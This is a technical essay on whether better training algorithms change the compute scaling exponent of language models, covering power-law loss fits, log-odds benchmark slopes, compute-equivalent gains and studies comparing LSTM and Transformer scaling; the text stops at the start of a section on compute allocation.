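# Does the compute elasticity of language-model performance change as algorithms improve?

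## Compute elasticity and the two ways an algorithm can improve

Compute elasticity measures how strongly a language model's performance responds to a proportional change in the computation used to train it. A language model is a neural network that learns from a large body of text to predict what comes next. These models improve as developers use more computation to train them, smoothly enough that developers plan on it. Researchers have also kept improving the training methods, including the network's architecture, the optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the network as it learns) and the choice of data. People in the field call all of these methods "algorithms". A new model normally comes with both more computation and better algorithms, so explaining past progress or forecasting the next few years requires some view of how the two combine.

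The simplest view is that a better algorithm reduces the computation needed for a given result by the same factor at every scale. It might need a third as much, for example, whether the training run is tiny or enormous. The rival view is that a better algorithm changes the rate at which computation turns into performance, so the reduction may be hardly noticeable in a small experiment and very large in a run at the frontier.

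### Training compute, loss and the power law

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations in a training run, counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. The usual way of estimating it comes from Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. A model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and it consists of parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. Running one token through the network costs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards costs about twice that. The total is six operations per parameter per token, so a model with N parameters and D training tokens takes

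C ≈ 6·N·D

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026), a regression study of 809 models, uses this formula to estimate about 10^23.9 FLOP for Meta's Llama 2 70B and 10^27.6 for OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The GPT-4.5 figure relies on outside estimates because OpenAI has not published the model's size. The two models came out less than two years apart, and by these figures GPT-4.5 used about 5,000 times as much compute. Because compute varies so widely, researchers nearly always plot it on a logarithmic axis, where each equal step is a tenfold increase.

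Researchers measure performance in two main ways. The older one is pretraining loss. Before each token of some unseen text, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The loss is the average negative natural logarithm of the probabilities it assigned to the tokens that did come next. Lower is better. A loss of 3 corresponds to a typical probability of about 5 percent for the right token, and a loss of 2 to about 14 percent. The loss is also called cross-entropy or log-perplexity.

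Kaplan and colleagues found that loss falls as a power of training compute, with an exponent of about 0.05, across eight orders of magnitude. Their formula had no lower limit, although they pointed out that the curve must flatten before it reaches zero. Later versions build the limit in:

L = E + A·C^(−α)

E is the irreducible loss, the part no model can remove. A sentence can continue in several sensible ways, so even a perfect predictor would often give the actual next word a probability well below one. This floor depends on the text and should be the same for every model tested on it. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) uses a value of 1.9 for a common corpus of web pages and lists earlier fits for similar corpora that range from 1.68 to 2.01. The amplitude A sets how far above the floor a model is at a given compute, and the exponent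 α sets how fast that distance shrinks as compute grows.

If one subtracts the floor and takes logarithms, the curve becomes a straight line:

log(L − E) = log A − α·log C

The slope is minus the exponent. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical work on deep learning, treats the power law as a local empirical model rather than a universal theorem, because slopes differ between experimental regimes.

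*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines elasticity, a term from economics, as the percentage change in an output that follows from a one percent change in an input, with other inputs fixed. The elasticity of a power function is constant and equals its exponent. The loss above the floor is a power function of compute, so its elasticity with respect to compute is −α. The elasticity of the total loss moves toward zero as the model improves, because the floor makes up a growing share of that loss.

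*On the Smallness of the Large Language Models Scaling Exponents* (2026) gives a typical range of 0.05 to 0.10 for language-model exponents and calculates that, at 0.1 and with no floor, halving the loss takes 2^10, or 1,024, times the resources. With a floor, the same arithmetic applies to the excess loss above it. If a model has a loss of 3.9 and the floor is 1.9, ten times the compute reduces the excess from 2.0 to about 1.6, and 1,024 times the compute reduces it to 1.0. With an exponent of 0.12, the same halving needs only about 320 times the compute. Raising the exponent by 0.02 cuts the compute needed by about two thirds, so it matters whether research changes the exponent at all.

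The floor, E, also makes the exponent, α, hard to estimate. Developers usually fit E, A and α on small pilot runs and extend the curve upwards. As *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) shows, the forecast error caused by an error in the exponent grows in proportion to the logarithmic distance from the pilot runs, and uncertainty about the floor is correlated with uncertainty about the other two numbers. In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues fitted scaling laws to more than 200 published results, but left the floor out of most of their fits because their data constrained it so poorly.

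### Benchmark scores and log-odds

Loss depends on the test text and on how the model splits it into tokens, so figures from different developers are hard to compare, and many developers publish none. Benchmark scores are easier to find. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions, and a model's score is the share it answers correctly.

A score lies between 0 and 1, so it cannot keep rising in a straight line as compute grows. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, explain the shape it takes instead. While a benchmark is too hard for a model, the score sits near the bottom. Once the benchmark is too easy, the score sits near the top. In between, it climbs roughly in line with the model's ability, and since the passages between these stages are gradual, the whole is an S-shaped curve. (The bottom is often above zero. Blind guessing on four-option questions earns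 25 percent, and careful studies subtract that first.)

The logit transformation straightens the S. It replaces the score y with the natural logarithm of its odds, y/(1 − y). A score of 0.5 becomes 0, a score of 0.9 becomes about 2.2, and a score near 1 can go on rising without limit. The model for benchmark scores is then a straight line in the logarithm of compute:

ln(y/(1 − y)) = a + b·log10(C)

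The coefficient b is the compute slope, the benchmark counterpart of the exponent for loss. Mertens and colleagues put it at 0.79 for MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Ten times the compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds, which multiplies the odds by e^0.79, or about 2.2. The score itself rises by a smaller factor that depends on where it starts, as the following table shows for a model that begins at 20 percent.

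| Training compute, relative to the start | Odds | Score | Elasticity of the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 0.25 | 20% | 0.27 |
| 10× | 0.55 | 36% | 0.22 |
| 100× | 1.21 | 55% | 0.15 |
| 1,000× | 2.67 | 73% | 0.09 |
| 10,000× | 5.89 | 85% | 0.05 |

Converting the slope to an elasticity requires natural logarithms on both sides. A tenfold increase in compute is 2.303 in natural logs, so the elasticity of the odds is 0.79/2.303, or about 0.34. One percent more compute raises the odds by about a third of a percent, whatever the model's score. A small rise in the log-odds raises the score, y, by y(1 − y) times that rise, or by (1 − y) times that rise in proportion to the score. The elasticity of the score is therefore 0.34·(1 − y), shown in the last column of the table, and it shrinks towards zero as the score nears 1.

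That shrinkage comes from the test's ceiling. On a plot of raw scores against compute, the returns to compute would rise and then fall even if algorithms never improved. The slope of the log-odds is more useful because a change in it could reflect a change in the algorithms.

The size of an elasticity also depends on how performance is measured. Cunningham and colleagues report an elasticity of capability with respect to compute of about 6.5, defining capability as the exponential of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a composite of many benchmarks from the research group Epoch AI. They note that the figure would differ under another definition. Comparing the size of that 6.5 with the 0.34 for the odds on MMLU-Pro or the 0.05 for loss is therefore meaningless, but we can still ask whether each elasticity changes on its own scale when algorithms improve. The answers may differ between measures,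 because a constant slope in log-odds does not by itself guarantee a constant exponent in loss.

### A parallel shift and a steeper line

On a plot of log-odds against the logarithm of training compute, models that share one training method fall along a rising straight line. A better method gives a second line, and the question is how the second lies relative to the first.

Suppose it runs parallel, higher by a distance δ. Write β for the common slope. A model trained the new way with compute C has log-odds of a + δ + β·log10(C). To match it, the old method needs some larger amount M·C, which gives a + β·log10(M·C), or a + β·log10(M) + β·log10(C). The two are equal when β·log10(M) = δ, so

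M = 10^(δ/β)

C has dropped out, so switching to the new method is equivalent to multiplying compute by M at every scale. Mertens and colleagues use this conversion. After their regression accounts for compute and developer, models from the last release period (mid-2024 to early 2025) score 0.692 higher in log-odds than models from the first (ending in autumn 2023). With a slope of 0.789, M is 10^(0.692/0.789), or 7.5. Their main equation gives all periods the same slope, so it assumes that M is the same at every scale.

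The slope matters even when it is constant, because converting a shift in the line into compute means dividing by the slope. The flatter the line, the more compute it takes to climb a given distance, so the same shift converts into a larger compute multiplier. Uncertainty about the slope therefore makes the multiplier very uncertain. In their benchmark study, Ho and colleagues took the slope from families of models with a common training recipe. Their estimate of the annual efficiency gain was about 5 times with the slope of the first Llama family, 4 times with that of Llama 2 and 20 times with that of Llama 3.1.

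Now let the new line be steeper. The old one has intercept a0 and slope b0, the new one a1 and b1. The old method matches a new-method run of size C when it uses an amount C′ such that

a0 + b0·log10(C′) = a1 + b1·log10(C)

Solving for C′ and dividing by C gives the gain:

C′/C = 10^((a1 − a0)/b0) · C^(b1/b0 − 1)

If the slopes are equal, the last factor is 1 and the formula reduces to the constant multiplier. If b1 is larger than b0, the gain grows with compute as C^(b1/b0 − 1). If the lines cross at a compute level C*, the formula simplifies to (C/C*)^(b1/b0 − 1), because the first factor only determines where they cross.

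In a hypothetical example, the slope rises from 0.8 to 1.0 and the lines cross at 10^20 FLOP, where both methods have log-odds of −3. The ratio of the slopes is 1.25, so the gain grows as the fourth root of compute.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Old method: log-odds (score) | New method: log-odds (score) | Compute the old method needs to match the new |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^18 | −4.6 (1.0%) | −5.0 (0.7%) | 0.3× |
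| 10^20 | −3.0 (4.7%) | −3.0 (4.7%) | 1× |
| 10^22 | −1.4 (20%) | −1.0 (27%) | 3× |
| 10^24 | 0.2 (55%) | 1.0 (73%) | 10× |
| 10^26 | 1.8 (86%) | 3.0 (95%) | 32× |

Below the crossing point the new method is worse, so a laboratory that tested it only on small runs would reject it. The difference in raw scores is also a poor guide to the compute gain. It widens from 7 points at 10^22 FLOP to 18 at 10^24 and then narrows to 9 at 10^26, although the compute gain grows throughout. A comparison at one scale cannot distinguish the two kinds of improvement. At 10^22 FLOP this steeper line passes through the same point as a parallel line with a constant gain of about 3, but by 10^26 the predicted gains differ by a factor of ten.

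The same algebra applies to loss. A constant multiplier M turns A·C^(−α) into A·(M·C)^(−α), which equals (A·M^(−α))·C^(−α), so it changes the amplitude but not the exponent. If the new method raises the exponent from α0 to α1 and the floor stays the same, the gain grows as C^(α1/α0 − 1). Gundlach and colleagues fitted exponents of 0.067 for the LSTM, an older kind of network, and 0.093 for the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models.

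An algorithmic improvement is scale-invariant if its gain is the same at every scale, and scale-dependent if its gain varies with compute. A higher exponent is the simplest form of scale dependence. A better rule for dividing compute between parameters and tokens can also save more compute at some scales than at others, even though its effect is not a simple change of exponent.

### Compute-equivalent gain and effective compute

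The last column of the table gives the compute-equivalent gain. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) introduced this measure in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* to compare improvements that show up on different benchmarks in different units. They take a model trained with compute C, measure its performance with and without the improvement, and estimate the compute C′ that the unimproved method would need to reach the improved performance. The gain is C′/C. They calculated it at whatever scale the original experimenters had used, and noted that gains from an enhancement and gains from scale might compound in ways they had not tried to measure. For example, prompting a model to reason step by step tends to help large models more than small ones.

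A single number of this kind fully describes a scale-invariant innovation, but for a scale-dependent one it applies only at a particular scale. Gundlach and colleagues therefore distinguish the compute-equivalent gain function, which covers all scales, from the multiplier, which is the function's value at one chosen scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* gives a hypothetical example in which a scale-independent algorithm that doubles efficiency at 10^15 FLOP also doubles it at 10^25, whereas a scale-dependent one might double it at 10^15 and multiply it by 1,000 at 10^25. If the gain follows the power-law formula above, a slope 27 percent steeper is enough to produce that increase, because the advantage builds up over ten orders of magnitude.

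Davidson's definition and the table measure the gain at a given compute for the new method, while the function in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* measures it at a given compute for the old one. The choice makes no difference if the gain is a constant multiplier, but it does in the invented example. There, the gains are about 3 and 32 when the new method uses 10^22 and 10^26 FLOP, but about 2.5 and 16 when the old method uses those amounts. Two studies can therefore report different gains "at 10^26 FLOP" even if their underlying results are the same.

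Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms relative to a reference method. If current algorithms are ten times as efficient as the reference method, a run of 10^25 FLOP counts as 10^26. Ho and colleagues (2024) used this idea to estimate the pace of algorithmic progress. They replaced parameters and data in the scaling law with effective parameters and effective data, let both grow exponentially over time, and kept the exponents fixed. They estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months. They also saw some prior reasons to think that progress might change the exponents.

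Most forecasts that use effective compute assume the constant multiplier. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) multiplies yearly growth of 1.5 times from better hardware, 2.5 times from larger investment and 3 times from algorithms, and rounds the product down to tenfold growth in effective compute per year. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) combines a 10,000-fold increase in physical compute over a decade with a roughly 1,000-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency to get a ten-million-fold increase. The second forecast keeps the historical ratio between growth in compute and growth in efficiency, but it still counts each efficiency gain the same for a run of any size.

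In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) assume that the length of task an AI system can complete is a function of the product A·C, where A stands for algorithms and C for training compute, so doubling either has the same effect. Cunningham and colleagues use the same form and state that it requires algorithmic progress to be free of scale effects. In the 2025 benchmark study, Ho and colleagues acknowledged that algorithmic progress might change the slope as well as the level, but assumed that it changes only the level because they lacked the data to check.

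If the slope does change, effective compute is no longer physical compute multiplied by a constant A. In the invented example, effective compute in units of the old method grows as C^1.25, so a tenfold increase in physical compute counts as an 18-fold increase, and A depends on the size of the run. The question is therefore whether better algorithms leave the compute elasticity of performance unchanged, so that one multiplier describes them at every scale, or raise it, so that their value grows with compute.

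## The case that better algorithms leave the exponent unchanged

On this view, a better algorithm lowers the whole loss curve but leaves it just as steep. Gundlach and colleagues describe this as the general opinion in the field, though they think some innovations are exceptions.

### Curves that move without tilting

They cite experiments by Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), reported in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*. Epoch AI's *Scaling Laws Literature Review* dates the modern study of scaling laws from this work. Theorists had mostly expected loss to fall in proportion to the amount of training data raised to the power −1/2 or −1. The team, at Baidu, measured the exponent in practice by training a leading network design on random subsets of a dataset, each about twice the size of the last. For each subset they searched for the best model size, then plotted the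 best loss against the amount of data. Their exponent therefore describes how loss falls with more data when the model grows too.

Hestness and colleagues trained three kinds of word-level language model on between 0.1 and 40 percent of a billion-word corpus. Two were LSTMs, one with two layers and one with four, and the third was a recurrent highway network, which has a different architecture. All had an exponent of 0.0656, to within 1 percent, although the four-layer LSTM did about 1.5 percent worse throughout. Changing the optimiser also made little difference to the exponent in models that predict text one character at a time. It was 0.0936 with plain stochastic gradient descent and 0.0954 with Adam, a more elaborate method. Adam lowered the error by about 5 percent throughout, about as much as using 1.7 times the data would. Two very different speech recognition systems also shared an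 exponent, of about 0.30. Hestness and colleagues had not yet found anything that changed the exponent.

Bansal, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Data Scaling Laws in NMT*, extended the comparison to Transformers and to machine translation on a much larger scale. They trained English-to-German models on between 500,000 and 512 million sentence pairs and fitted this curve:

L = κ·(1/D + c)^p

D is the number of sentence pairs, κ sets the level of the curve, c reflects the limited size of the model and p is the exponent. While data are scarce, 1/D is much larger than c and the loss falls as D^(−p). Once data are plentiful, c dominates and the loss levels off.

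An exponent of 0.285 fitted all three designs: a Transformer with separate parts for reading and writing, a Transformer with only the writing part (like the GPT models), and a hybrid that reads with a Transformer and writes with an LSTM. Only κ and c differed. The hybrid had the highest κ, at 2.011, and the writing-only Transformer the lowest, at 1.817. To make up that difference, the hybrid needs (2.011/1.817)^(1/0.285), or about 1.4, times as much data, and this factor is the same at any loss as long as data are the constraint. Similarly, when bad sentence pairs were filtered out of a web corpus, using the better of two filters had the same effect as having about 1.8 times as much data, and the exponent stayed at about 0.28.

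These comparisons use one exponent for all the curves and show that it fits closely, but a close fit would not reveal a difference of a few percent between the curves' exponents. Bansal and colleagues also left open whether the result would hold for very different architectures. Within the Transformer family, it seems to hold for language models too, since Gundlach and colleagues found that changes made after 2017 barely alter the exponent.

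A more basic limitation is that algorithms with equal data exponents can have different compute exponents. In the character-level experiments of Hestness and colleagues, the best model size grew with dataset size D as D^0.78 for gradient descent and D^0.92 for Adam. Compute is proportional to parameters times tokens, so if every run makes the same number of passes over its data, compute grows as D^1.78 and D^1.92. Dividing the data exponents by these powers gives compute exponents of about 0.053 for gradient descent and 0.050 for Adam. Adam's exponent is therefore slightly larger for data but slightly smaller for compute. The difference is small, and the experiments were not designed to measure it.

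### Why the data might set the exponent

If such different networks learn at the same rate, the reason may be the data they learn from. Bansal and colleagues point to a conjecture that the data exponent reflects the dimension of the "data manifold". A long list of numbers can describe any passage of text, but most such lists correspond to nonsense. The manifold is the much thinner region that real text occupies, as a country's roads occupy only a little of its surface. Its dimension, d, is the number of independent directions in which one can move while staying inside it.

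If D training examples are spread over the manifold, the typical gap between a new example and its nearest training example shrinks as D^(−1/d). Halving the gap takes twice as many examples on a line but 2^10, or 1,024, times as many in ten dimensions. The network has learned the right answers at the training examples and has to estimate the answers between them. If the true answers vary smoothly and the network in effect draws straight lines between known points, its error grows as the square of the gap. Near its minimum, the loss grows as the square of the error, so the excess loss is proportional to the fourth power of the gap, and therefore to D^(−4/d).

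That exponent has no term for the architecture or the optimiser. A better network might fit better lines and so reduce the error by a constant factor, but it would still have to cover the same d dimensions. Taken literally, an exponent of 0.0656 corresponds to a manifold of about 61 dimensions, and an exponent of 0.285 to one of about 14.

Another explanation assumes that predicting text takes many separate skills, some needed far more often than others. It also assumes that the kth most common skill matters in a share of predictions proportional to k^(−(1+s)), where s is a positive number. A network learns the common skills first. Once it has learned the n most common, the remaining loss comes from the rarer ones, whose shares add up to a total proportional to n^(−s). If each skill takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to the model's size, N, and the loss falls as N^(−s).

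Data work in a similar way. If a network needs some minimum number of examples to learn a skill, the rarest skill it can learn has a frequency proportional to 1/D. That makes n proportional to D^(1/(1+s)), so the loss falls as D^(−s/(1+s)). Both exponents depend only on s, which describes how quickly skills become rarer in the text. An algorithm that halved the parameters or the examples needed per skill would have the same effect as doubling the model or the dataset, which is the constant multiplier that most forecasts assume.

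Both theories allow exceptions. *Precision Machine Learning* (2022), a study of how networks can reach very low error, treats 4/d as only a lower bound on the exponent and looks for ways to exceed it. A network might do so by exploiting structure beyond smoothness. For instance, if the function it is learning combines parts that each depend on a few variables, the network can learn each part in a few dimensions. In the skills account, an algorithm could change the exponent by making rare skills disproportionately easier to learn.

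Changing the data, which also counts as algorithmic progress, is the most obvious way to change the exponent. Bansal and colleagues replaced the human-written English in their sentence pairs with machine translations of the German, a common way of obtaining more training data, and the exponent fell from about 0.28 to about 0.19. A larger translation model did not restore it. They also note that changes to the inputs had altered the exponent in research on images. If the data determine the exponent, better architectures and optimisers should not change it, but better data might.

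### The main historical estimate

Experiments like these cover a handful of methods. The main attempt to measure progress across the whole field is the 2024 study by Ho and colleagues. They gathered about 400 models from 226 papers, along with results from 25 models they tested themselves. Each model had been scored on WikiText-103, WikiText-2 or Penn Treebank, which are standard collections of text. About 231 models, published between 2012 and 2023, had the loss, date, parameter count and dataset size the analysis needed. To stop a few papers from dominating, the main fit uses at most three models from each, which removes about 50 more.

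Their starting point is the "Chinchilla" scaling law, which researchers at DeepMind published in 2022. It separates the loss due to a finite model from the loss due to finite data. Ho and colleagues replaced the actual parameters and tokens with effective ones:

L = E + A/N_eff^(α_N) + B/D_eff^(α_D)

N_eff = N·e^(g_N·(Y − Y0))

D_eff = D·e^(g_D·(Y − Y0))

Y is the year of publication and Y0 is a reference year. Better algorithms increase effective parameters at the rate g_N and effective data at the rate g_D. The scaling exponents, α_N and α_D, stay constant over time. Since compute is about 6·N·D, effective compute grows at the rate g_N + g_D, and the compute needed for a given loss halves every ln 2/(g_N + g_D) years.

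In the published version, the exponents are 0.083 for parameters and 0.030 for data. The growth rate is about 1.27 a year for data and slightly below zero for parameters, so nearly all the measured progress comes from better use of data. Together, the two rates give a halving time of about 6.6 months, close to the median of 6.1 months that Ho and colleagues obtained by refitting the equation to resampled data.

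They chose this equation after comparing about 90 specifications, which combined 15 forms of the equation with six strengths of a penalty that discourages large coefficients. In some forms, for example, only data efficiency improves, and in others each text collection has its own rate of progress. They judged each specification by leave-one-out cross-validation, which means fitting the equation to every model but one, predicting the loss of the model left out, and repeating this for each model. The preferred equation has separate constants A and B for each text collection but shared exponents and growth rates, and it leaves out the floor E. It explains about 91 percent of the variation (R²) in the held-out losses.

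In their first preprint, Ho and colleagues gave a headline halving time of eight months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 5 to 14 months. In the published abstract, they give a 90 percent interval of about 2 to 22 months. The preprint's interval came from the preferred equation alone, whereas the published one pools estimates from different forms of the equation, so much of the added width is uncertainty about which equation is right. The published range is very wide, from a 64-fold gain each year (halving every 2 months) to a gain of about 1.5 times (halving every 22 months).

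Ho and colleagues were wary of projecting the trend across scales. Their central estimate implies that algorithmic progress between 2014 and 2023 had the same effect as using about 22,000 times as much compute, but they could not find a direct gain as large as 10,000 times in their data. They thought some older techniques had probably lost their value as models grew, and some newer ones might do little for small models.

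### Did the exponents move?

Three of the 15 forms, numbered 13 to 15, allow for different or changing exponents. One gives Transformers different exponents from other networks. The other two let the exponents change over time:

α_N(Y) = α_N + r_N·log Y

α_D(Y) = α_D + r_D·log Y

The constants r_N and r_D set how fast the exponents change. In one of these two equations, changing exponents are the only form of algorithmic progress. The other also includes growth in effective parameters and data.

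Ho and colleagues concluded that changes in the exponents had contributed negligibly to progress. In the equation with both kinds of progress, growth in effective parameters and data accounted for most of the improvement. The equation in which only the exponents change predicted held-out losses about as badly as an equation with no algorithmic progress. The fitted values of r_N and r_D were also very small, generally around 0.001 to 0.01.

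Their cross-validation results are less decisive than this suggests. The table below gives the mean squared prediction errors from the published version; lower is better.

| Form of the equation | Error with no penalty | Error with a penalty (five strengths) |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred: fixed exponents, growing effective parameters and data | 0.048 | 0.047–0.048 |
| Preferred, with separate exponents for Transformers | 0.044 | 0.045 |
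| Changing exponents and growing effective parameters and data | 0.048 | 0.046–0.049 |
| Changing exponents only | 0.051 | 0.063–0.064 |
| No algorithmic progress | 0.064 | 0.063–0.065 |

Ho and colleagues write that their preferred equation outperforms the three alternatives, though these typically reach an R² between 0.88 and 0.91. In the first preprint, it did outperform the alternative with separate exponents for Transformers. In the published results, however, that alternative has a lower error than the preferred equation at every penalty strength. This does not prove that Transformers scale more steeply. The alternative has no separate constant for Transformers, so a steeper slope may reflect a shift in level instead. But it does mean that predictive accuracy is not the best evidence for a single set of exponents.

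The data could hardly distinguish between the candidate equations. Later models were usually also larger, so an equation in which every model improves with time fits nearly as well as one in which large models improve most. About 80 percent of the models with known compute lie between 4 × 10^17 and 10^22 FLOP. In that range, Ho and colleagues found it hard even to tell the exponents of the Chinchilla law from those of Kaplan and colleagues, although the two sets are far apart. When they related loss to total compute alone, they got an exponent of 0.004, about a tenth of Kaplan's figure, and set that equation aside as implausible. Researchers also tend to publish the models that did well, which makes the equations harder to distinguish.

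The small values of r_N and r_D mean little without their units. The formula multiplies them by the logarithm of the year, so their effect depends on where the count of years begins. If a value of 0.01 were instead a yearly change, it would add 0.11 to an exponent between 2012 and 2023, which is more than either exponent's initial value.

| What the rate multiplies | Change in exponent, 2012–2023, at a rate of 0.001 | Change at a rate of 0.01 | The latter relative to the exponents for data (0.030) and parameters (0.083) |
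|---|---|---|---|
| The number of years elapsed | 0.011 | 0.11 | 367% and 133% |
| The logarithm of the year, with 2012 as year 1 | 0.0025 | 0.025 | 83% and 30% |
| The logarithm of the calendar year | 0.000005 | 0.00005 | 0.2% and 0.07% |

The effect in the middle row would be substantial, because even a modestly steeper slope gives an advantage that grows over many orders of magnitude of compute. But Ho and colleagues define Y as the current year, which suggests that the last row applies. On that reading, they are right that the fitted exponents barely moved.

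The same formula makes it hard for the exponents to change, because the logarithm of the calendar year rises by only 0.0055 between 2012 and 2023. Raising an exponent by 0.02 over that period would require a coefficient of about 3.7 on this logarithm, hundreds of times the largest values that Ho and colleagues report. Because the logarithm of the year is about 7.6, the constant part of the exponent would have to drop to about −28 to compensate. A penalty on large coefficients makes such a fit unlikely.

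The published errors are consistent with this explanation. With any penalty, the equation in which only the exponents change does no better than an equation with no progress. Without a penalty, its error falls to 0.051, most of the way to the preferred equation's error. This is a single result, and the first preprint shows no such drop, so it may be an accident of the fitting procedure. Even so, the equation's poor performance is weak evidence against changing exponents, because the penalty may have caused it. The controlled experiments with matched networks are better evidence for a constant exponent than this historical test, even though they measured data rather than compute.

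### The fixed slope in the Rosetta Stone index

Later work on benchmarks makes the same assumption. In their 2025 study, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho and colleagues placed 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale of capability and difficulty. To estimate algorithmic progress, they related capability to training compute:

C = k·log F + b

Here C is capability, F is training compute in FLOP, and the logarithm is natural. The slope k is the increase in C per unit of log F, and b represents the quality of a model's algorithms. k was fixed at 0.168, the average slope of three generations of Meta's Llama models with four models in each, and b was then calculated for every other model. Among the most capable models of their time, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

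Ho and colleagues call the fixed slope the most important weakness of this method, and they lacked the data to test it in detail. If progress also changed the slope k, they write, compute requirements could be falling faster at 10^25 FLOP than at 10^21. The slopes they averaged were 0.18 for the first Llama generation, 0.20 for the second and 0.12 for Llama 3.1. Taken at face value, the last figure would mean that the slope had fallen. They were suspicious of that figure but had no strong reason to exclude it. Four models per generation are too few to establish a trend in either direction.

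If the slope did rise, this method would record the change as an improvement in b. Suppose k were 0.01 higher for new models than the method assumes. A model trained with 10^25 FLOP would then appear to have better algorithms than one trained in exactly the same way with 10^21 FLOP. The apparent improvement would be 0.01 times the natural logarithm of 10,000, or about 0.09, which is nearly a third of the measured yearly progress and would come entirely from scale.

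They describe their estimates as higher than those of earlier work, including the 2024 study, but broadly consistent with them. This agreement gives some support to the estimated average pace of progress, but not to the fixed slope, because both headline estimates assume that better algorithms leave the response to compute unchanged.

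## The case that some innovations raise the exponent

Gundlach and colleagues began to doubt the fixed exponent because the known improvements did not account for the efficiency gain that Ho and colleagues had estimated, a factor of about 22,000 in roughly a decade. They took a modern Transformer with 3.6 million parameters and undid its improvements one at a time. No single reversal increased the compute needed by as much as a factor of two. Reverting four improvements together increased it by a factor of only 1.33, although multiplying their separate effects predicts 3.55. Removing one component from a system built around it apparently does more harm than returning to the whole older design.

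Even the full step from an LSTM to a modern Transformer cut the compute needed by a factor of only 7.9 at this scale. Other studies suggested further factors of about 2 for mixture-of-experts designs (networks that use only some of their parameters for each token), 3 for better datasets and 1.6 for better ways of splitting text into tokens. Multiplied together, these gains come to about 76, which leaves a factor of nearly 300 in the historical estimate unexplained. Perhaps some improvements save compute by a far larger factor in large models than in small ones.

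### An old and a new architecture, scaled side by side

To test this, Gundlach and colleagues trained three families of models at many sizes and compared the slopes of their loss curves. One family was LSTMs, which read text one token at a time and store what they have read in a fixed-size memory. The other two were Transformers, which can look back directly at every earlier token. One followed the original 2017 recipe, and the other added the four later changes just mentioned, to the activation function, the normalisation, the encoding of word positions and the learning-rate schedule.

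The Transformers had between 1.6 and 29 million parameters and the LSTMs between 1.6 and 20.5 million. The team trained all of them on C4, a public corpus of web pages, with the same tokenizer. Each model trained on 40 tokens per parameter, about twice the usual recommendation, so that no run would stop before it reached the lowest loss possible with its compute. The learning rate, which sets the optimiser's step size, can easily distort such a comparison. The team therefore tried eight learning rates at each of 11 sizes, separately for each family, and fitted a rule for how the best rate changes with size. They then took the lowest loss each family reached at each level of compute, subtracted a floor of 1.9 and fitted a power law from 10^16 FLOP upwards.

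| Family | Exponent | 95% interval | Amplitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.067 | ±0.001 | 39.7 |
| Transformer, 2017 recipe | 0.089 | less than ±0.0005 | 74.9 |
| Transformer, modern recipe | 0.093 | less than ±0.0005 | 86.2 |

The move from the LSTM to the 2017 Transformer raised the exponent by a third, while later changes raised it by only about 4 percent, from 0.089 to 0.093. The intervals separate these two values, but they reflect only the scatter of the points around each line. Gundlach and colleagues expect larger errors from tuning, the choice of floor and the dataset, and they treat the later changes as scale-invariant. A slight difference in tuning could produce a gap of 0.004.

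Exponents from different studies are not comparable at this level of precision. Another study of Transformers with the same tokenizer found values from 0.092 to 0.106, while the Chinchilla fit, which used different data and a different tokenizer, gives about 0.154. That spread is wider than the gap between the LSTM and Transformer exponents, so the evidence for a change comes from the matched comparison of the two.

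### From small runs to the frontier

With these exponents, the gain of the 2017 Transformer over the LSTM grows as C^(0.089/0.067 − 1), or about C^0.33, so each tenfold increase in compute slightly more than doubles it. Gundlach and colleagues put the Transformer's advantage at 7.9 times at about 10^15 FLOP, 29 times in larger runs and about 77 times at the compute developers were using in 2017. The table below uses the published fits to calculate the gain at several levels of Transformer compute. The last row is approximate because the exponents are rounded.

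| Training compute of the Transformer (FLOP) | Gain over the LSTM, 2017 recipe | Gain over the LSTM, modern recipe |
|---|---|---|
| 10^16 | 14× | 15× |
| 10^17 | 29× | 37× |
| 10^18 | 62× | 91× |
| 10^20 | 280× | 540× |
| 1.3 × 10^22 | 1,400× | 3,600× |

The last row is the compute level that Gundlach and colleagues take as the 2023 frontier, nearly five orders of magnitude above their own runs. From the unrounded fits, they get a 1,309-fold gain for the 2017 recipe. They multiply this by 1.3 for later changes to the Transformer and by 2 for mixture-of-experts, for a total of about 3,360. (The first version of the paper had 6,930.) Since the factors multiply, we can compare their logarithms, and the logarithm of 1,309 is 88 percent of that of 3,360. On this account, scale-dependent changes produced nearly all the progress.

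The total is still 6.5 times smaller than Ho and colleagues' total, but the unexplained gap was previously nearly 300-fold, and better data and many small innovations could explain the rest. At 10^16 FLOP, however, the gain over the same period could be as low as 20-fold, less than the 32-fold hardware improvement expected from Moore's law over a decade.

The total depends on treating the post-2017 changes as a constant factor of 1.3. If the small difference between the two Transformer exponents is real, the value of these changes also grows with compute. Using the modern line directly, as in the right-hand column, and keeping the factor of 2 for mixture-of-experts would roughly double the total, to about 7,000.

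### A gain that grows without a new exponent

A factor of 3.7 within the 1,309 comes from a better rule for dividing compute between parameters and training tokens, not from changes in architecture.

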